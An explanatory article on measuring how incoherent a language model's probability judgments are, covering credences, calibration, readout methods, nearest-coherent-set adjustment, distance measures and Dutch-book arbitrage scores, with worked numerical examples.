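# Measuring AI beliefs by how far their probability judgments are from coherence

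## Degrees of belief and how they are read from a language model

Someone asks a language model how likely candidate A is to win an election for a single seat, and the model answers 60%. In a new conversation, they ask about candidate B, who is running for the same seat, and the model again answers 60%. Either answer could be reasonable on its own, but we can tell before the election that the two are inconsistent, because only one candidate can win and so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

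People make the same kind of mistake, and researchers who study human judgment correct it by replacing the original answers with the nearest set of probabilities that are consistent with each other. This method, called coherence adjustment, would lower the probabilities for both candidates to 50%. The size of the correction measures how inconsistent the original answers were. The same method is easy to apply to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, because they can answer thousands of probability questions. But the meaning of the result depends on some older ideas about probability and on how the probabilities are obtained from the model.

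### Events, credences and the rules of probability

An event is anything that will either happen or not, such as A winning the seat, a share price falling tomorrow, or rain on a given day. A credence is a degree of belief that an event happens, or that a statement is true, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), so 60% is a credence of 0.6. According to Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence*, a person's credence corresponds roughly to how far she is disposed to presuppose the statement when she reasons and acts. People have credences even when they don't put numbers on them. The number someone gives when asked is an elicited probability, which may not express a credence. This distinction matters a good deal for language models because they output numbers, but many people dispute that they believe anything.

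The rules that probabilities must obey, the axioms, are few. A statement that has to be true gets probability 1, one that cannot be true gets 0, and everything else falls somewhere from 0 to 1. The remaining rule covers combinations. For any two events,

P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B).

If A and B exclude each other, "A and B" has probability 0, so the probability that one of them happens is P(A) + P(B). The election answers break this rule because they imply a probability of 1.2 that A or B wins, and no probability can exceed 1. If B is "not A", one of the two must happen, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that checks whether a claim has support and assigns a probability of 0.7 that it does and 0.6 that it does not. These add up to 1.3 instead of 1. A residual is the amount by which answers miss a particular identity, which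 is 0.3 in this example.

The probability of a conjunction has both an upper and a lower limit. Every day that is rainy and cold is a rainy day, so "rainy and cold" cannot be more probable than "rainy". If rain has probability 0.7 and cold 0.6, the probability of both must be at least 0.3, because otherwise the probability of rain or cold would exceed 1. Someone who answers 0.7 for rain, 0.6 for cold and 0.2 for both is therefore incoherent, even though any two of those answers are compatible.

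So coherence belongs to a whole set of answers: a set is coherent if some single probability distribution could have produced all of it. To check the weather answers, list the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. There are four: rain and cold, rain only, cold only, neither. Then try to spread a total weight of 1 over them. The answer for "both" fixes the first weight at 0.2, which leaves 0.5 for rain only and 0.4 for cold only. That already makes 1.1, and "neither" would need a weight of −0.1. No distribution fits. (The classic argument for caring about this is that anyone who trades bets at incoherent probabilities can lose money whatever happens.)

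### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

That check uses only the logical relations between the events, not the weather that actually occurred, so coherence can be checked even when accuracy cannot. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) could therefore ask for the probabilities of one-day stock returns two, five and ten years ahead and score the coherence of the answers immediately.

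Coherence guarantees very little about the truth. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. So is a system that sorts cases into three categories by always giving each category a probability of 1/3 and the other two combined 2/3. Li and colleagues note that such a system would pass every test in their battery and convey nothing about any case. Probabilities that perfectly match the true frequencies, however, must be coherent, as Zhu and Griffiths (2024) observe in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*.

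The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which meteorologists have applied to weather forecasts since 1950. It is the average squared difference between each probability and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives rain chances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on three days and it rains only on the first, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and the Brier score is about 0.163. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

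Squaring the distance between report and outcome means that people expect the best score when they report their actual credence. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, and a worse 0.25 if she exaggerates to 0.9. If the distance were not squared, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would do better by exaggerating. Joyce uses this sort of comparison to argue that unsquared distance is a poor standard for judging beliefs.

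Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many cases. If a model attaches 0.8 to fifty claims and forty turn out true, it is calibrated at that level; if only thirty do, it is overconfident. But calibration is a weak requirement. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes a model that attaches its own average success rate to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never helps anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. Calibration also depends on the choice of questions, because the same probabilities look badly calibrated when scored only on the questions the model got wrong.

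The Brier score depends on both calibration and what forecasters call resolution, the ability to sort likely cases from unlikely ones. A model that is right on 70% of questions and gives a probability of 0.7 every time scores 0.21. Suppose it could instead split the questions into two halves, one it gets right 90% of the time and one it gets right 50% of the time, and gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. It would be just as well calibrated, but its score would be 0.17, which is lower and therefore better. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a case of low resolution in small Qwen models. The models' stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the signals compared but the worst Brier score, because it clustered near the average.

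Both measures need outcomes, and calibration needs many of them. There is a partial exception when exactly one of three labels applies to each case. A third of all the statements "this label applies" are then true, whichever labels are correct, so if a model gives those statements an average probability of 0.4, its probabilities are too high overall. Li and colleagues can establish this without knowing any of the right answers, but they can't tell from the average which cases the model got wrong.

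### Three ways to read a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A readout is a method for getting the probability of an event from this process, and there are three main ones.

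The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. Andrews and Sarkar told each model that it was a probabilistic forecaster and showed it sixty days of a stock's returns. They asked how probable it was that the next day's return would fall in a certain range, and required a single figure between 0 and 1 with four decimal places. This method works on any model, including those whose developers keep the internals private. It assumes that the model can introspect accurately, which means that it has some degree of confidence, that its words depend on that confidence, and that the figure it gives matches it.

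Each step is open to doubt. People often write that they are 90% sure, and a model could learn where such phrases belong without having any confidence of its own. Keeling and Street (2024) add in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that, because replies are sampled at random, any single reply is one of several the model might have produced. Paying according to the Brier score, the remedy economists use with people, does not help. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) remark in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model cannot receive the payment and that it is unclear whether it would care.

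Still, a model's stated confidence is related to both its internal activity and its behavior. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activity just after it finished an answer explained 38% of the variation in its stated confidence beyond what the token probabilities explained. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model sixteen different requests about each of 500 cases in three fields. The requests included probability questions, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They tested whether one hidden number per case could predict all the responses. For the best models it predicted them well, and the answer to a single probability question provided over 90% of that predictive power. This supports the view that these models have beliefs in the sense of a quantity that makes behavior predictable, but leaves open whether anything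 inside them should be called a belief.

The second readout uses the model's token probabilities instead of its report. The researcher words the question so that the reply is "yes" or "no" and looks up the probability of each word before one is sampled, which requires a model that exposes these probabilities. The method assumes that the probability of producing the word "yes" equals the model's degree of confidence that the answer is yes. Keeling and Street object that credences attach to propositions, whereas these probabilities attach to strings of characters, and that every rule for converting one into the other has problems.

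Suppose, as an invented example, that the next-token probabilities are 0.55 for "Yes", 0.05 for "Absolutely", 0.20 for "No", 0.12 for "Probably", and 0.08 for assorted irrelevant words. Counting "Yes" alone gives 0.55, and adding its synonym "Absolutely" gives 0.60. Dividing that by the total for affirmative and negative words gives 0.75. Li and colleagues use a version of this last rule, adding up the variants of "yes" and "no" among the hundred likeliest tokens and rescaling. None of these rules counts "Probably", which is relevant but weaker than "Yes", and there is no obvious way to convert a 12% chance of that word into a probability for the proposition. Rewording the question can also change all of these figures.

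When an answer runs to several words, or the token probabilities are hidden, researchers often estimate the output distribution by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If 95 replies out of 100 name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the estimated probability of that answer is 0.95. Treating this estimate as a degree of belief assumes that the spread of a model's replies matches its uncertainty about the world, an assumption that Matta and colleagues find is usually left unstated. The spread also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the output distribution. At a temperature near zero, even an unsure model gives its most likely answer almost every time. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1, though they see no positive reason to expect the distribution to reflect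 the model's credences even at that setting.

Studies that compare stated numbers with token probabilities disagree about which is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical.

The third readout uses the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer of its network produces as it processes a sentence. A researcher collects activations for many statements already known to be true or false and trains a small separate program, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe's only input is the activations, not the sentence itself. In the common version, it computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, which is the elicited probability. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this method to inferring from a brain scan whether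 someone believes a claim.

Probing assumes that the model marks statements as true or false somewhere in its activations, and that the probe has found that mark rather than something correlated with it. Earlier probes failed on this point because they did not carry over to negated sentences, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. A probe may also respond to how likely a sentence is as text, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges of its own truth probes. Or it may learn the classification task from its training examples instead of revealing what the model encodes, a risk that *Not One Belief* (2026) points out. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask that the representation be coherent as well as accurate, work the same way across subjects, and play a part in producing the model's output.

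Coherence needs some care as a test of probes, because one family of probes is trained to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. If such a probe's probabilities do add up to 1, this may be due to the probe's training rather than to the underlying model.

### Separate and joint questioning

Researchers usually ask each related question in a separate session. A model carries nothing from one conversation to the next, but within a conversation its answers depend on everything written so far, including its own replies. If it had already answered 60% for candidate A, it could subtract to get 40% for B, and the two answers would be coherent no matter what it would have answered about B alone. Andrews and Sarkar also give a practical reason, which is that in ordinary use different people ask related questions in sessions that share no context.

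Joint questioning puts the related events into one request. In some trials, Andrews and Sarkar asked about as many as fourteen events at once, in random order. Li and colleagues sent ten questions together under identifiers that did not reveal their logical structure. This procedure tests whether a model can reconcile its answers when it has them side by side, but a good result does not show that the separate answers came from one consistent view.

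Separate sessions, however, may not share a belief to begin with. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times from scratch, then sampled probabilities repeatedly from each line of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to one case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Probabilities from two sessions could therefore conflict because the model reasoned differently in each, even if each session is consistent in itself.

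When a model's stated probabilities break a rule of probability, the fault could also lie in the readout. Matta and colleagues argue that a broken rule refutes the combination of two claims, that the model's underlying beliefs are coherent and that the readout measures them accurately, but does not by itself show which one is false. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that existing readouts might miss these credences even if models have them.

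The value of coherence adjustment for language models depends on two questions. The first is whether the adjusted probabilities prove more accurate than the originals once the outcomes are known. The second is whether answers that are far from any coherent set show that the model has no belief on the matter, or an unstable one. Even if the adjusted probabilities are more accurate, the second question remains open, because adjustment might improve the forecasts of a system that has no beliefs.

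## Finding the nearest coherent set and scoring the distance

Answering either question requires an exact way to make the correction. Suppose that A and B are two of several candidates for one seat, so they can't both win, and that a model gives three answers in separate sessions:

P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.3, P(A or B) = 0.6.

The first two answers imply 0.8 for the third, so the residual is 0.2. The rules of probability show that the answers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Raising the third answer to 0.8 would make the set coherent, and so would lowering the first to 0.3. Under the coherent approximation principle, the correction is the coherent set closest to the original answers.

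### Building the coherent region

Putting the events in a fixed order turns the answers into a point in three-dimensional space, (0.5, 0.3, 0.6). The three possible outcomes are that A wins, B wins or somebody else wins. A table records which events happen in each outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Event | Answer | A wins | B wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
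| B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A or B | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the last three columns is a coherent set of answers, the one that a person certain of that outcome would give. A less certain person spreads a total weight of 1 over the outcomes. If a victory for A gets weight a and a victory for B gets weight b, the three events have probabilities a, b and a + b, and this set of answers is a weighted average of the columns. The coherent region consists of all such averages. Here it is a flat triangle with the columns as its corners, and the model's answers lie outside it. The same construction works for any finite list of events. Predd, Osherson and colleagues give a short proof of this result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) and credit it to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

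The last step is to find the point of the triangle nearest to the answers. The squared distance from the answers to a coherent point (a, b, a + b) is

(0.5 − a)² + (0.3 − b)² + (0.6 − a − b)².

At the minimum, the derivatives of this sum with respect to a and b are zero, which gives 2a + b = 1.1 and a + 2b = 0.9. Solving these equations gives a nearest coherent set of about 0.433 for A, 0.233 for B and 0.667 for "A or B". The answers for A and B have each gone down by about 0.067, a third of the residual, and the answer for "A or B" has gone up by the same amount.

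An equal split sometimes gives a result outside the coherent region. With answers of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.3, for example, it would make the probability of B negative. The nearest coherent set instead has B at exactly 0 and the other two events at 0.4. Standard software for quadratic programming, which minimizes a sum of squares subject to linear constraints, handles such cases.

### The surveyor's problem

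The equal split goes back to *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978), which compares someone judging probabilities to a surveyor. Measured angles and distances usually conflict with the laws of geometry, because every measurement contains some error, so the surveyor adjusts them until they fit. In one example, one of the paper's three authors estimated the probabilities of another's possible causes of death. He gave 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for any other disease and 0.12 for an unnatural death, which adds up to 0.95 instead of 1. Another subject's probabilities for five causes of death added up to 0.83, and the adjustment raised each of them by a fifth of the shortfall.

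The comparison also gives a reason to minimize squares. Lindley and colleagues supposed that the person has a coherent set of "true" probabilities, and that each answer equals the true value plus a random error. If the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and are equally large on average, and if the investigator has no strong prior opinion, then the nearest coherent set is the best estimate of the true one. More reliable answers should move less. If the typical error for "A or B" is half that for A alone or B alone, the nearest set in the running example becomes 0.411, 0.211 and 0.622, because the third answer absorbs only a ninth of the residual. Lindley and colleagues had their subject give a range around each answer to find out which ones were reliable.

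These assumptions are harder to defend for a language model. The surveyor knows that there is a real triangle on the ground, but we don't know whether any coherent credences lie behind a model's answers. It is also doubtful that the model's errors are independent. Lindley and colleagues expected a person's errors on related questions to be correlated, because the same considerations come to mind each time, and a model that overrates candidate A in one session will probably overrate A in the next. Any list of numbers between 0 and 1, even a random one, has a nearest coherent set, so finding one is no evidence that the model had true probabilities to recover.

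Lindley and colleagues also described an approach in which an outside investigator treats the answers as evidence and forms her own probabilities. For example, a meteorologist might say 0.6 before every rainy day and 0.4 before every dry one. His probabilities for rain and no rain could be coherent, in which case adjustment would not change them, but an investigator who knew his record could be sure of rain whenever he said 0.6. This approach can extract far more information from a forecaster's answers than coherence adjustment can, but it requires knowing the forecaster's record as well as his answers.

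The psychologist Daniel Osherson and several collaborators worked on the problem from 1997 onward. Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001), in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, used an optimization program to find the coherent distribution nearest to college students' estimates for weather events. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, extended the idea to panels of experts and proposed what they called the coherent approximation principle. The method pools all the experts' answers, even if each expert judged different events, and takes the nearest coherent set as the panel's joint opinion. If every expert is coherent and judges the same events, the result is their average, as Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues explain in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. When several answers concern the same event, researchers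 can replace them with their average and weight that average by the number of answers. This is convenient for language models, since researchers often ask a model the same question many times.

### Different measures of distance

Distance can be measured in several ways. The Euclidean, or straight-line, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.115 for the three changes in the example. The root mean square divides that sum by the number of answers before taking the root. This gives 0.067, which can be read as a typical change per answer. A third measure is the largest single change, and the nearest coherent set is then the one that makes this change as small as possible. The largest change in the example is also 0.067, because all three changes are equal.

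Binary KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) comes from information theory. For an answer p and a coherent value q, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

added up over all the events. Under a scoring rule based on logarithms, this is the extra penalty to expect from reporting q for events that actually happen with frequency p. Swapping p and q gives a slightly different measure, and Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, consider both versions.

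The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.4 for 0.8 and about 4.6 for 0.99. A log-odds residual is the difference between the two sides of an identity, measured in log-odds. In the example, the answers for A and B add up to 0.8, with log-odds of 1.39, and the answer for "A or B" is 0.6, with log-odds of 0.41, so the residual is 0.98. Unlike the other measures, a log-odds residual applies to one identity at a time and does not produce an adjusted set.

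| Measure | Nearest coherent set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.433, 0.233, 0.667 | 0.115 |
| Root mean square | 0.433, 0.233, 0.667 | 0.067 |
| Largest single change | 0.433, 0.233, 0.667 | 0.067 |
| Binary KL, answers first | 0.425, 0.243, 0.668 | 0.030 |
| Binary KL, coherent values first | 0.427, 0.242, 0.668 | 0.029 |
| Log-odds residual | none | 0.98 |

The choice of measure barely changes the adjusted probabilities in this example, but it does change the scores, especially near 0 and 1. For an event and its negation, answers of 0.50 and 0.49 add up to 0.99, as do answers of 0.01 and 0.98, so both pairs have a Euclidean distance of 0.007. But the log-odds residual is 0.04 for the first pair and 0.70 for the second, and the KL divergence is about seventeen times as large for the second. Whether a score should be more sensitive near 0 and 1 depends on its use. An answer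 of 0.98 for the negation implies that the event has a 1 in 50 chance rather than 1 in 100, which doubles an insurer's expected claims.

Lindley and colleagues favored log-odds in some cases because they thought people judge probabilities more precisely near 0 and 1 than near 0.5. But they noted that most people are very sure of the 0.5 for a coin toss and much less sure of the probability that a thumbtack will land a certain way, so a probability's position on the scale is only a rough guide to how precisely people judge it.

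Logarithmic measures can fail when a model answers exactly 0 or 1, because the log-odds of those answers are infinite. KL divergence with the coherent values first is also infinite if the model answers 0 for an event to which every coherent set near its other answers gives a positive probability. Researchers who use these measures must first replace such answers with nearby values, such as 0.001 for 0, and the score then depends on the values they choose.

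The largest single change works well as a score, but it has a different weakness, which is that it often leaves several adjusted sets tied for nearest. Suppose the model also gives 0.4 for rain on election day, which has no logical connection to the result. Any value from 0.333 to 0.467 for rain leaves the largest change at 0.067, so this measure provides no reason to keep the original 0.4. Euclidean distance gives a single nearest set, and so does any Bregman divergence, the family of measures that Predd and colleagues use in their work on scoring rules. That family includes squared Euclidean distance and KL divergence with the coherent values first, and adjustments made with it have an accuracy guarantee.

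The choice of distance measure also matters when researchers combine several judges' probabilities. They can adjust each judge's probabilities to be coherent and then average them, or average first and then adjust. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) finds that both orders give the same result if the distance measure matches the kind of average. Squared Euclidean distance matches the ordinary average, and KL divergence matches the geometric average, which multiplies the judges' probabilities instead of adding them. If the pair is mismatched, the order can change the result.

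### Distance as a guaranteed profit

The largest-change distance can also be understood in terms of money. Suppose the model had to buy and sell bets with anyone at its own stated probabilities, so that a bet paying a dollar if A wins would cost 50 cents. A bettor who knows nothing about the election sells the model a bet on A and a bet on B, and buys a bet on "A or B" from it. Each bet pays a third of a dollar if it wins. She receives about 26.7 cents for the two bets she sells and pays 20 cents for the one she buys. If A or B wins, she owes a third of a dollar on one of the bets she sold and collects the same amount on the one she bought. If neither wins, nobody owes anything, so she keeps 6.7 cents whatever happens.

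A combination of bets that makes money in every outcome is a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar score language models by arbitrage profit, the largest profit a bettor could guarantee if the stakes on the bets she buys and sells total at most one dollar. In the example this profit is 0.067 dollars, the same number as the distance to the nearest coherent set when distance is the largest change to any one probability.

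No other bets can guarantee more than 6.7 cents. Suppose the adjusted probabilities, 0.433, 0.233 and 0.667, were the true chances. Each of the model's prices would then differ from the fair price by 6.7 cents per dollar, so a bettor with a dollar to stake could make at most 6.7 cents on average, and a guaranteed profit can't be higher than the average profit.

The two quantities are equal for every list of events. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, bᵢ the bettor's stake on it (negative if she sells), and Mᵢⱼ the entry for event i and outcome j in the table of events and outcomes. Her profit in outcome j is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all events. She wants stakes that maximize her profit in the worst outcome.

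Her worst outcome is also her worst average over outcomes, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value that goes into it. So instead of letting an opponent choose the outcome, we can let him choose a probability distribution over outcomes. Each distribution gives the events a coherent set of probabilities q, so the guaranteed profit is

max over stakes b of [ min over coherent q of Σ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ) ].

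The expression is linear in the stakes and linear in q, and both range over closed, bounded and convex sets. Under these conditions the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, allows the maximum and the minimum to trade places:

min over coherent q of [ max over stakes b of Σ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ) ].

Now the bettor sees q before she chooses. She does best by putting the whole dollar on the event with the largest gap between qᵢ and pᵢ, buying if the stated price pᵢ is below qᵢ and selling if it is above. Her profit equals that gap, so the opponent picks the coherent set that makes the largest gap as small as possible. The resulting profit is the largest-change distance. It is zero exactly when the answers are coherent, which is de Finetti's theorem.

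The guaranteed profit equals the largest change only under this particular cap on stakes. If the squares of the stakes had to add up to at most 1 instead, the same argument would give the Euclidean distance. In the example, the bettor could then stake 0.577 on each event and guarantee 11.5 cents. Expressing these distances in money makes them easier to interpret, but it doesn't establish any one of them as the right measure.

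Andrews and Sarkar give an actual case of a Dutch book against a language model. The model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it and 0.8167 to the two combined. With these probabilities as betting prices, the combined range was priced above the sum of its parts, so a bettor would buy the two parts and sell the whole. With a stake of a third of a unit on each bet, the guaranteed profit is about 0.011 units.

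### Why an exhaustive test is possible

De Finetti's theorem is a representation theorem, meaning it proves that behavior meets certain conditions if and only if a single well-defined object could account for it. Here the behavior is a set of stated probabilities, the condition is that no Dutch book exists, and the object is a probability distribution. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) argues for using representation theorems to evaluate AI systems. Because de Finetti's theorem holds in both directions, if no bets guarantee a profit, no further test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent. A researcher who checks only selected identities, such as P(A) + P(not A) = 1, could miss an incoherence. Like any coherence check, the Dutch book test is label-free, meaning it doesn't require knowing the outcomes.

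The other theorems Andrews discusses concern choices instead of stated probabilities. Afriat's theorem covers purchases on a budget. If a model buys basket X when it could have afforded Y, and at other prices buys Y when X would have cost less, no consistent ranking of the baskets explains both purchases. The usual score is the largest fraction to which the budgets can be shrunk so that no such contradictions remain, so a perfectly consistent buyer scores 1. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in an experiment Andrews cites, better than people in comparable studies, although the tests involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets. A theorem by Echenique and Saito covers investments that pay off in different circumstances, and is the basis for a joint test of beliefs and preferences. Andrews found no study that applied this test to a language model.

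Andrews recommends giving the model a single role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether a model's answers in different roles ought to agree. If a Dutch book combines answers from two roles, those answers do contradict each other, but this is weaker evidence of confusion within either role.

### The faces of the coherent region

The stakes in the running example are in the proportion −1, −1 and +1. These are the coefficients, with their signs reversed, in the identity that the answers broke, P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B) = 0. They match because of the shape of the coherent region. Hess and Levine treat this region as a polytope, the general term for flat-sided shapes such as polygons and polyhedra, and characterize its facets, the largest flat pieces of its boundary. Each facet corresponds to a linear inequality that holds in every possible outcome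 and becomes an equality in the outcomes at that facet's corners.

The weather answers from earlier, 0.7 for rain, 0.6 for cold and 0.2 for both, show how this works. The outcomes are rain and cold, rain only, cold only, and neither. As points they are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), the corners of a lopsided pyramid with four triangular faces:

- P(both) ≥ 0
- P(both) ≤ P(rain)
- P(both) ≤ P(cold)
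- P(rain) + P(cold) − P(both) ≤ 1

Each face leaves out one corner, and its inequality requires that the outcome at that corner not have negative weight. The three answers are coherent if they satisfy all four inequalities. They break only the last, for the face that leaves out "neither", by 0.1. The nearest coherent set is 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233, which lies on that face and gives "neither" a weight of exactly 0. The coefficients of the broken inequality again show which bets to make. Someone who sells bets on rain and cold and buys one on "both", at prices set by the answers and with each bet paying a third of a dollar, is sure to make at least 3.3 cents, and makes 36.7 cents if the day turns out dry and warm.

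In the election example, the region is only a flat triangle, because P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) holds in every outcome. The answers lie off the plane that contains the triangle. The triangle's edges represent the remaining requirements, that P(A) and P(B) are at least 0 and P(A or B) is at most 1.

With more events, some faces involve many answers at once, and incoherence can escape every simple check. Suppose that a model gives 0.5 for each of three events and 0.1 for each pair of them happening together. Any two of the events and their conjunction are coherent. But at least one of the three events would have to happen with probability 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 or more, so the six answers together are not. The face that they cross has the inequality

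P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) ≤ 1.

A researcher who tested only negations and pairs would have judged this model coherent. The linear program that computes the arbitrage profit works from the table of outcomes, so it finds the violation without a list of faces. Hess and Levine also have practical reasons for finding the nearest coherent set. A person who learns that her beliefs conflict may want to move to the closest coherent ones, and a market maker needs coherent prices to avoid offering a Dutch book. Hess and Levine apply the method to language models and to merging expert forecasts.

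### Conditional probabilities

Conditional probabilities make the coherent region curved. The probability of A given X, written P(A | X), must satisfy P(A and X) = P(X) × P(A | X). Lindley and colleagues describe a meteorologist who gives 0.4 for rain on the first day, 0.8 for rain on the second day if the first is wet, and 0.2 for rain on both, although the first two answers imply 0.32 for both. Coherent answers have the form (x, y, xy). Both (0.2, 0.2, 0.04) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.64) are coherent, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5, 0.34), is not, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

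When the region is not convex, several coherent sets may be equally near, and a search that improves its guess step by step can get stuck at a set that is nearer than its neighbors but not the nearest overall. Taking logarithms would turn the products into sums, but it would also make the addition rules nonlinear, which Lindley and colleagues regard as a fundamental difficulty. To get around it, they start from a guess, treat the surface as flat nearby, solve that simpler problem and repeat from the new point. For the meteorologist, the nearest coherent set is about 0.347, 0.776 and 0.269. The corrections are now unequal because how much a change in one factor alters the product depends on the size of the other factor.

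Checking whether such answers are coherent is still easy. Once the conditional answer is fixed at 0.8, P(both days) must equal 0.8 times P(first day), which is a linear condition on the weights of the outcomes. The problem becomes nonlinear only when the conditional probability and P(first day) can both vary.

The difficulty also disappears if the probability of the condition is known. In an example from Lindley and colleagues, someone gives a probability of 0.7 for an energy crisis in the next decade, 0.5 for a crisis if new solar technology arrives, and 0.8 if it doesn't. If the probability of the new technology is fixed at 0.5, the two conditional answers imply 0.65 for a crisis. The adjusted probability of a crisis is 0.67, whether one measures distance in probabilities or in log-odds. It is closer to 0.65 than to 0.7 because the implied figure averages two answers, whose errors partly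 cancel if they are independent.

These complications long kept researchers from applying the method to conditional questions. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) knew of no earlier use of the coherent approximation principle with nonlinear constraints of this kind. Their data came from a task in which people used a turtle's genes to judge which of two species it belonged to. To keep the computation manageable, they adjusted the conditional and unconditional answers separately.

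### The cost of long lists

Long lists are a problem even without conditional probabilities, because the number of outcomes can double with every event. Ten events with no logical connection have 1,024 possible combinations, thirty have more than a billion, and each combination needs a weight. A fast test of coherence would also be a fast way to check whether a list of logical formulas can all be true at once, since we could give every formula a probability of 1 and test whether those probabilities are coherent. Checking the formulas is NP-hard, and no known method does it quickly for every list.

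People rarely judge events that involve more than two or three basic ones, and the fast method of Predd and colleagues uses this. They put each conjunction or disjunction in a small group with its parts, and each event in a group with its negation. Their program makes each group coherent in turn by the smallest possible change, and repeats the cycle until the numbers settle, which took no more than ten rounds in their data. The program took about ten seconds on an ordinary computer of the time to process 1,598 answers from 47 business students about combinations of thirty basic events concerning stocks. The earlier program of Osherson and Vardi took several hours.

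This faster method guarantees coherence only within each group. The program would leave the three events with probabilities of 0.5 and joint probabilities of 0.1 for each pair unchanged, because each group is coherent by itself. Even when the result is fully coherent, it may not be the nearest coherent set, because correcting the groups one after another can lead to a different one. Researchers who design their own questions can usually avoid these problems by keeping the number of outcomes small enough to test the whole set at once. Andrews and Sarkar divide each day's stock return into four ranges, so even four days together produce only 256 outcomes, and a linear program of that size runs quickly.

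### Comparing scores

The score depends on the number and choice of events, so comparing scores from different lists is risky. Adding an event can never reduce the largest-change distance, because a coherent set within a given distance of every answer on the longer list is also within that distance of every answer on the shorter one. In terms of bets, the bettor can always ignore the new event. For example, the answers 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B are coherent by themselves, so their distance is 0. The distance rises to 0.067 if the model also gives 0.6 for "A or B". If the model then gives 0.5 for "neither A nor B wins", the distance rises to 0.1, because someone can sell bets on A, B and "neither" for a total of $1.30 per dollar of payout when exactly one of them will pay.

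The measures can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the model's answer for "neither" is 0.4 instead, which agrees with its 0.6 for "A or B". The largest change stays at 0.067. The Euclidean distance rises from 0.115 to 0.126, because any change to the answer for "A or B" now requires an equal and opposite change to the answer for "neither". But the root mean square falls from 0.067 to 0.063, because it averages the squared changes over four answers instead of three. A study that reported root mean squares could make a model look more coherent by adding unrelated questions that are easy to answer consistently.

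The highest possible score also depends on the list. If a model gives 1 to both an event and its negation, the worst possible answers, the largest-change distance is 0.5. In the running example, the worst answers are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for "A or B", which have a distance of 0.667. The same residual can also give different distances. In the earlier election example, the two answers of 0.6 for rival candidates add up to 0.2 more than their limit, which matches the residual in the running example. But each must move by 0.1, because two answers share the correction instead of three.

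Rounding alone can raise any of these scores above zero. If someone has a credence of one third in each of three exclusive and exhaustive events and reports two decimals, they will say 0.33 three times and appear slightly incoherent, because the reports sum to 0.99. With two decimals, rounding can add as much as 0.005 to the largest-change distance. Because of rounding, Collins and colleagues treated Euclidean distances of up to 0.01 as zero in the turtle task. Andrews and Sarkar required four decimals, which lowers the possible contribution to 0.00005.

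The simplest safeguard when comparing models is to give every model the same events in the same format. To find out whether models do worse on closely related questions, Andrews and Sarkar kept every list at eight questions, four about single returns and four about pairs of returns. In one version, the four pairs covered every way in which one of the single events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability the model gave for that event. In the other version, the pairs were spread over different single events, so this constraint didn't apply.

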